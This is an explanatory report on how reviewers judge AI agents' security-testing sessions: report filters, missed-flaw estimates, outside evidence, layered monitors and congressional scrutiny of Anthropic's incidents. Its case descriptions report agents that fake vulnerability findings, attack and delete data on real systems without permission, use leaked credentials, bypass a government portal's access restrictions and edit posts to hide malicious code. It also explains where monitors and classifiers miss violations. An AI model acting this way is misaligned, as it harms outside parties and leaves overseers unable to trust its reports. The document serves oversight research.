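Projects have tried several ways to reduce the number of reports a person must read. Each removes a different kind of bad report but can also reject good ones.

| Method | What it removes | What gets past it | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on unmodified code | Invented flaws | Harmless or intended behaviour | Real flaws that are hard to trigger |
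| Independent second agent | Weak reasoning and trivial problems | Errors that both agents make | Real flaws that it misjudges |
| Automatic re-testing | Flaws already repaired, and repairs that fail | Mistakes in the original test | Flaws that appear only sometimes |
| Limits on submissions | Excess volume | Bad reports within the limit | Good reports beyond it |

Demonstrations work best where software can detect the failure. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not, and all 112 Firefox bugs they had submitted using an earlier model proved real. No comparable tool can determine whether a customer should be able to open a particular page.

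Agents can also produce invalid demonstrations of a vulnerability. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an account of how the internet company scans its own code, describes agents that edited a program so that their attack would succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs every test against the original code. It treats any finding without a working test as false, which saves time but will discard some real flaws.

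Cloudflare then has a second agent try to disprove each finding. This agent cannot file its own findings, and a later stage uses a different model. About 12,057 of 20,799 candidates survived. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong code left 7,245 for engineers.

Those numbers come from Cloudflare, which sells security services, and they measure how much reading the filters saved rather than how accurate the filters were. Cloudflare says it cannot estimate how many real flaws it misses. The largest saving in the later stage came from merging duplicates, which is less likely to discard real flaws than judging which findings are harmless. Duplicates are also a growing burden for open-source maintainers, because many people now run similar tools on the same code.

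Re-testing takes little effort once a reproducer exists, because a computer can run it on the newest version before anyone reads the report and again after a repair. Cloudflare requires the test to fail before the repair and pass afterwards, but still has a person review every change, since a repair can stop the attack but break something else.

Submission limits are the bluntest method. GitHub now offers maintainers rate limits and structured reporting forms, and curl allows each contributor only two open code changes. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, curl temporarily suspended vulnerability reporting in July. AISLE says it submitted 29 findings the following month, of which curl judged 28 valid. A cap of two open reports would at first have held back 27 of the 29. Limits that rise with a reporter's record of valid findings would protect maintainers while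 delaying fewer valid reports, although new reporters would wait longer.

A sensible order is to run the reproducer automatically, merge duplicates, have a second agent look for missing evidence, and then have people judge reachability and harm. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the reports that the filters rejected, for the same reason they should sample dismissed flags.

### The flaws that nobody reported

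All these methods start from a report, so when an agent misses a flaw, the reviewer has nothing to reproduce, and the session may still look thorough. In *ATOBench*, where the flaws were known in advance, agents failed to deliver a supported finding in 95 of 225 sessions, even though the shop returned accurate responses. Reviewers of ordinary software have no list of known flaws to check against.

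Repeated searches can find bugs that a single search misses, so one clean result means little. Cloudflare found that one run of its early system caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught together, and mostly the simpler ones. AISLE says its August findings at curl came after other AI systems had reported nothing more. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, independently credits its tools with 35 published vulnerabilities in code that people and AI systems scan every day.

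The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one agent finds 30 real flaws, a second finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second agent found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all flaws, the total is

24 ÷ 0.4 = 60.

One agent found 30 flaws and the other found 24, including 12 that both found, so together they found 42 different flaws. If the agents' successes are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60, which leaves about 18 still to be found. But agents tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Using different models helps only if they miss different flaws.

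A reviewer can also check which parts of the software the agent examined. *ATOBench* asks its agents to list what they tested and what they left untested. Cloudflare divides the testing of each program into combinations of code area and attack type, and sends agents back to the thinly covered ones. It also repeats any search that ends without a finding, because an empty result often means something crashed. For the library's booking site, such a record could show that no agent had tried to open another visitor's booking, and the reviewer could order that test before accepting a clean report.

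## What reviewers need from outside the session

The session alone may not show whether a target was real, who authorised an action or whether anyone was harmed. Rerunning an attack can show that a flaw is real, but not that the agent had permission to attack the machine.

Late in one Opus 4.7 run, for example, the model called a function for deleting accounts on the real company's website. When Anthropic replayed the session and questioned the model, it replied that the call had probably deleted a real user's record. A reviewer with only the session could not be much more certain, but the company could check its database. Anthropic suggests that its offline monitor passed over the research model's actions for a similar reason, since the transcript alone may not show that any harm occurred.

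### Six kinds of outside evidence

A written scope lets a reviewer decide whether the agent had permission for an action. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A reviewer comparing those sessions with the prompt would have found fake identities and malicious code, but no written rule against either.

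The permission also has to come from somewhere other than the agent, since an agent may assume it has permission, as Opus 4.7 did. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, argues that a separate policy system should make and record each authorisation decision. The record would include the policy version, the facts behind the decision and any human approval. The article is an opinion piece by an engineer at the bank Capital One and doesn't test the idea, but such a record would have shown at once that nobody had approved Opus 4.7's target.

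Network records show where an agent's traffic went, which often reveals whether a target was real. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts said there was no internet access, so one connection to a public address would have contradicted them, whatever the agent believed. Network records can also expose falsified tool calls, such as those Wijk and colleagues found, because equipment outside an agent's control would still log the agent's actual connections. The destination is less informative when the test allows internet access, as AISI's did, and encryption usually hides what the agent sent.

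Account and permission logs help establish who owned a machine, who was acting on it and what they could do at the time. Anthropic says the research model stopped its attack after noticing that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise. A reviewer with a list of the exercise's accounts could have made the same comparison when the model first contacted the machine. Goli warns that agents sharing one account are hard to tell apart. A valid login also shows only that the credentials worked, and Mythos 5 entered the security company's database with genuine credentials that the company's own scanner had leaked.

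Reviewers usually need records from the affected machine or its owner to find out whether harm followed. Anthropic reported in July that 15 real systems had installed Mythos 5's harmful package. It now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. The likely harm is therefore much smaller, except for the vendor whose credentials leaked.

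Records from the practice target also help reviewers. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. A routine check that the target still responded could have ended the test before the agent looked elsewhere.

Agents can also alter outside records. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted during AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anyone who visited the page later would have needed the session or the platform's history to see the original posts.

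Reviewers need earlier sessions to tell whether an event is isolated. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" on the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. A reviewer who read only that session would see a curious detail, but a search of other sessions for the same company would have turned up all four runs.

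Reports from staff and outsiders can reveal problems that no monitor was set up to detect. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them for unassigned work. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

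Outsiders can also help only if they know there is something to look for. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines when, on 18 June 2026, it got around the access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. By then, an organisation that kept access logs for 60 days would have deleted its logs from 18 June.

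### How one verdict changes

Suppose the library runs a second test of its booking site and widens the scope to include its file store, files.library.test. The agent logs in, finds a folder called "test-data" and sends a request to delete it. The file store returns "Request accepted". In its reasoning, the agent describes the folder as left over from testing. A monitor flags the deletion, and a reviewer gathers evidence one piece at a time.

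| Evidence | What it shows | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The agent requested a deletion and the machine accepted | Can't tell |
| Written scope | The agent may use the file store but may delete only what it created | Probable breach |
| Network record | The machine's address belongs to a hosting company, not the library | Possible attack on an outsider; pause the test |
| Account logs | The library rents the machine, and the login was created for this test | No outsider involved; probable breach remains |
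| Earlier sessions | A previous run of the same test created the folder | Technical breach, apparently harmless |
| Records from the machine | A nightly job had since saved 40 visitors' bookings in the folder | Breach with real damage |
| Staff report | A librarian noticed the missing bookings and restored them from a backup | Breach with damage, now repaired |

The verdict becomes more serious three times and less serious three times. A reviewer who stopped after the earlier sessions would have closed the flag as harmless, with a sensible explanation supported by several independent records. The evidence covered permission and ownership, but the reviewer would not yet have checked what the deletion removed.

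Pausing the test after the network record was also the right decision, although the suspicion behind it proved false. An unnecessary pause would have delayed the test by perhaps an hour, but without a pause, a real attack on another company could have continued during that hour. Reviewers can therefore act on one worrying signal and wait for the others before deciding what happened.

### Replaying the incidents through other safeguards

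Reviewers might have had less to reconstruct if Anthropic had run its ordinary product safeguards during the tests. The company replayed the three incidents it studied in depth through two of these safeguards, its cyber classifiers and auto mode. The classifiers look for hacking activity and end the session when they find it. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each proposed action unless the user has already approved that type of action. If it denies an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent may try something else. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user to decide what to do.

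| Session | Cyber classifiers | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Average wait for three denials in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stopped it | 66% | 7 actions |
| Research model | Stopped it | 7% | About 3,100 actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Stopped it | 55% | 11 actions |

The last column assumes that each action has the same independent chance of denial. If that chance is p, the average wait is

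(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ × (1 − p)).

These figures are rough because real denials probably come in clusters, but they show why 7% is a much weaker result than it may sound. Auto mode would have denied some of the research model's actions, but it might never have brought the session to a person's attention. Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block the intended work of a capture-the-flag exercise, and this session looked unusually like one.

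A block also matters only if the agent responds to it. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked, and the research model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would mostly have contained Mythos 5, but did not test how often the model could get past it.

The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks because they were detecting the work that Anthropic had assigned. All three versions that Anthropic tried raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, while still reading the instructions, probably because these described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every session, including many from before the agent had reached the internet.

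Anthropic runs neither safeguard in its cyber evaluations because of these high flag rates. A classifier that stopped every run in the July search would have caught all six bad ones, but only one in 23,500 of its alarms would have been correct. It would also have prevented the company from measuring what the models could do, which is the purpose of the tests. Anthropic explains that outside evaluators work with reduced safeguards for the same reason.

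The monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents look for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access, rather than hacking in general. They reliably caught the behaviour in the replays, but Anthropic designed them with these incidents in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a different kind of breach. Their focus is still right, because scanning a practice machine and scanning a stranger's machine may require the same command, with only the destination changed.

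### When layers miss the same things

Before the incidents, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added more layers, but the more often these fail on the same sessions, the less protection they add.

For any two layers,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If each layer misses 20% of violations and their errors are independent, the second layer misses 20% of what gets past the first. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

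Now suppose that 15 of every 100 violations look exactly like assigned work, and neither layer can recognise any of them. Each layer also misses five of the other 85, independently of the other layer. Each still has a miss rate of 20%, but together they miss

15 + 85 × (5/85)² ≈ 15.3 violations in every 100.

The second layer removes less than a quarter of the first layer's misses, leaving 15.3 violations undetected. A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce that to about 15.0, although multiplying the three miss rates would suggest 0.8. A network check that caught 80% of the 15.3 remaining violations, however ordinary the sessions looked, would leave about 3. A record from outside the session can therefore be more useful than another model reading the same text.

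Anthropic's replays contain an example of each pattern. Both layers did poorly on the research model's session, which resembled a normal exercise. Auto mode blocked few of the model's actions, and the offline monitor flagged none of its tool calls. In the Mythos 5 session, the offline monitor accepted the claim of a simulation, but auto mode would still have denied two actions in three. Three sessions are far too few to estimate how often the layers fail together. A company could measure this by running all its layers on the same seeded violations and counting those that every layer misses. Separate miss rates are not enough, because two layers that each miss 20% could jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 20%.

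Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same software. In Anthropic's human-feedback traffic, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the biological classifiers and the recording of their flags. Reviewers therefore received no flags from these classifiers, and greater skill could not have helped them. If only the blocking had failed, they would still have received the flags and might have noticed that dangerous requests were getting answers.

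The sessions would not have revealed the fault either, because a conversation looks the same whether a classifier approved it or never ran on it. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months averaged roughly 400,000 a day, so a daily comparison of exchanges sent with exchanges checked, using counts kept outside the sessions, would have shown a large gap. Anthropic had also left these platforms out of its February risk report, so nobody assessing the company's risks was examining them.

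Anthropic could search the traffic later because it had kept the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises.

Knowing who had sent the messages saved a lot of reading, but it also meant that someone on one of Anthropic's own teams who misused the models could have escaped this review. Reading flagged transcripts could not show what the search had missed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks other similar gaps are more likely to exist, and that the company raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

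### Congress asks for evidence beyond transcripts

In a letter dated 10 August 2026 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 22 members of the US House of Representatives questioned the evidence for Anthropic's first account of its incidents. They wrote that the published evidence that the models believed they were in a simulation appeared to be the models' own written reasoning. They cited earlier Anthropic research that found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

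In their letter, the members asked whether Anthropic had tested the stated belief in any other way, such as by measuring the models' internal activity or rerunning the sessions with changed conditions. If not, they wanted to know why transcripts alone were strong enough evidence. They also asked whether Anthropic had verified Irregular's test environment, what logging and monitoring Irregular had used, and why it had not detected the incidents.

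Anthropic replied on 24 August, but Greg Casar, who had led the letter, found the reply insufficient. On 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had described follow-up experiments without giving their results and had not released the logs. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reading them. He also objected that nobody outside the company could check Anthropic's assurance that its product safeguards would have prevented the incidents.

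A week later, Anthropic published the results of its reruns and internal measurements, withdrew its original explanation and released the Mythos 5 transcript. This was a substantial answer to the members' question about the models' beliefs, which they had been right to ask. The replays also partly support Casar's objection about safeguards. The classifiers would have stopped every session, but auto mode would have blocked little of what the research model did.

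All the methods Anthropic used to study the models' beliefs start from the session, so they cannot show whether anyone had noticed strange traffic months earlier. Anthropic admitted in July that the network logs deserved a more thorough review, which suggests that some logs existed, but the company did not name anyone responsible for reviewing them.

### What extra context costs

Outside records often contain information about people who have nothing to do with the test. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of more than 400 users and read some of their chats, so the session already contains private data. Collecting the company's logs and user tables would expose more of it to reviewers. Anthropic withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the affected organisations, which also prevented outsiders from checking its account of the incidents.

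To expose less information about bystanders, a reviewer can ask the machine's owner a narrow question, such as whether a particular account still existed after a certain time. The owner can answer without handing over the account table. Network addresses and ownership records reveal less about bystanders, so it makes sense to check them first.

More context also takes time to review. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour reading a session and ten minutes on each of the six outside signals. A full review then takes 90 minutes, so a reviewer with 25 hours a week completes about 17 sessions instead of 50. If software attached the scope and the network destinations to every flag, checking both might take one minute. If the reviewer then spent another hour investigating one session in ten, the average would be 37 minutes, or about 40 sessions a week. This approach depends on choosing the right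 sessions to investigate, and one with a convincing innocent explanation could easily be left out.

Some context can make reviewers less accurate. A reviewer who learns that a filter rated a session harmless may start from that verdict and look for reasons to agree, an effect known as anchoring. This makes the review a less independent check, even if the reviewer reads just as carefully. If a filter wrongly clears 20% of violations and a reviewer working alone would miss 20% of those, 4% of all violations get past both. If seeing the filter's verdict raises the reviewer's miss rate on those cases to 60%, the share rises to 12%.

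Review software could reduce this effect by showing the session's actions first and hiding the monitor's score and any other reviewer's decision until the reviewer has entered a provisional verdict. The reviewer would still know that something had flagged the session, unless the queue also included some randomly chosen unflagged sessions.
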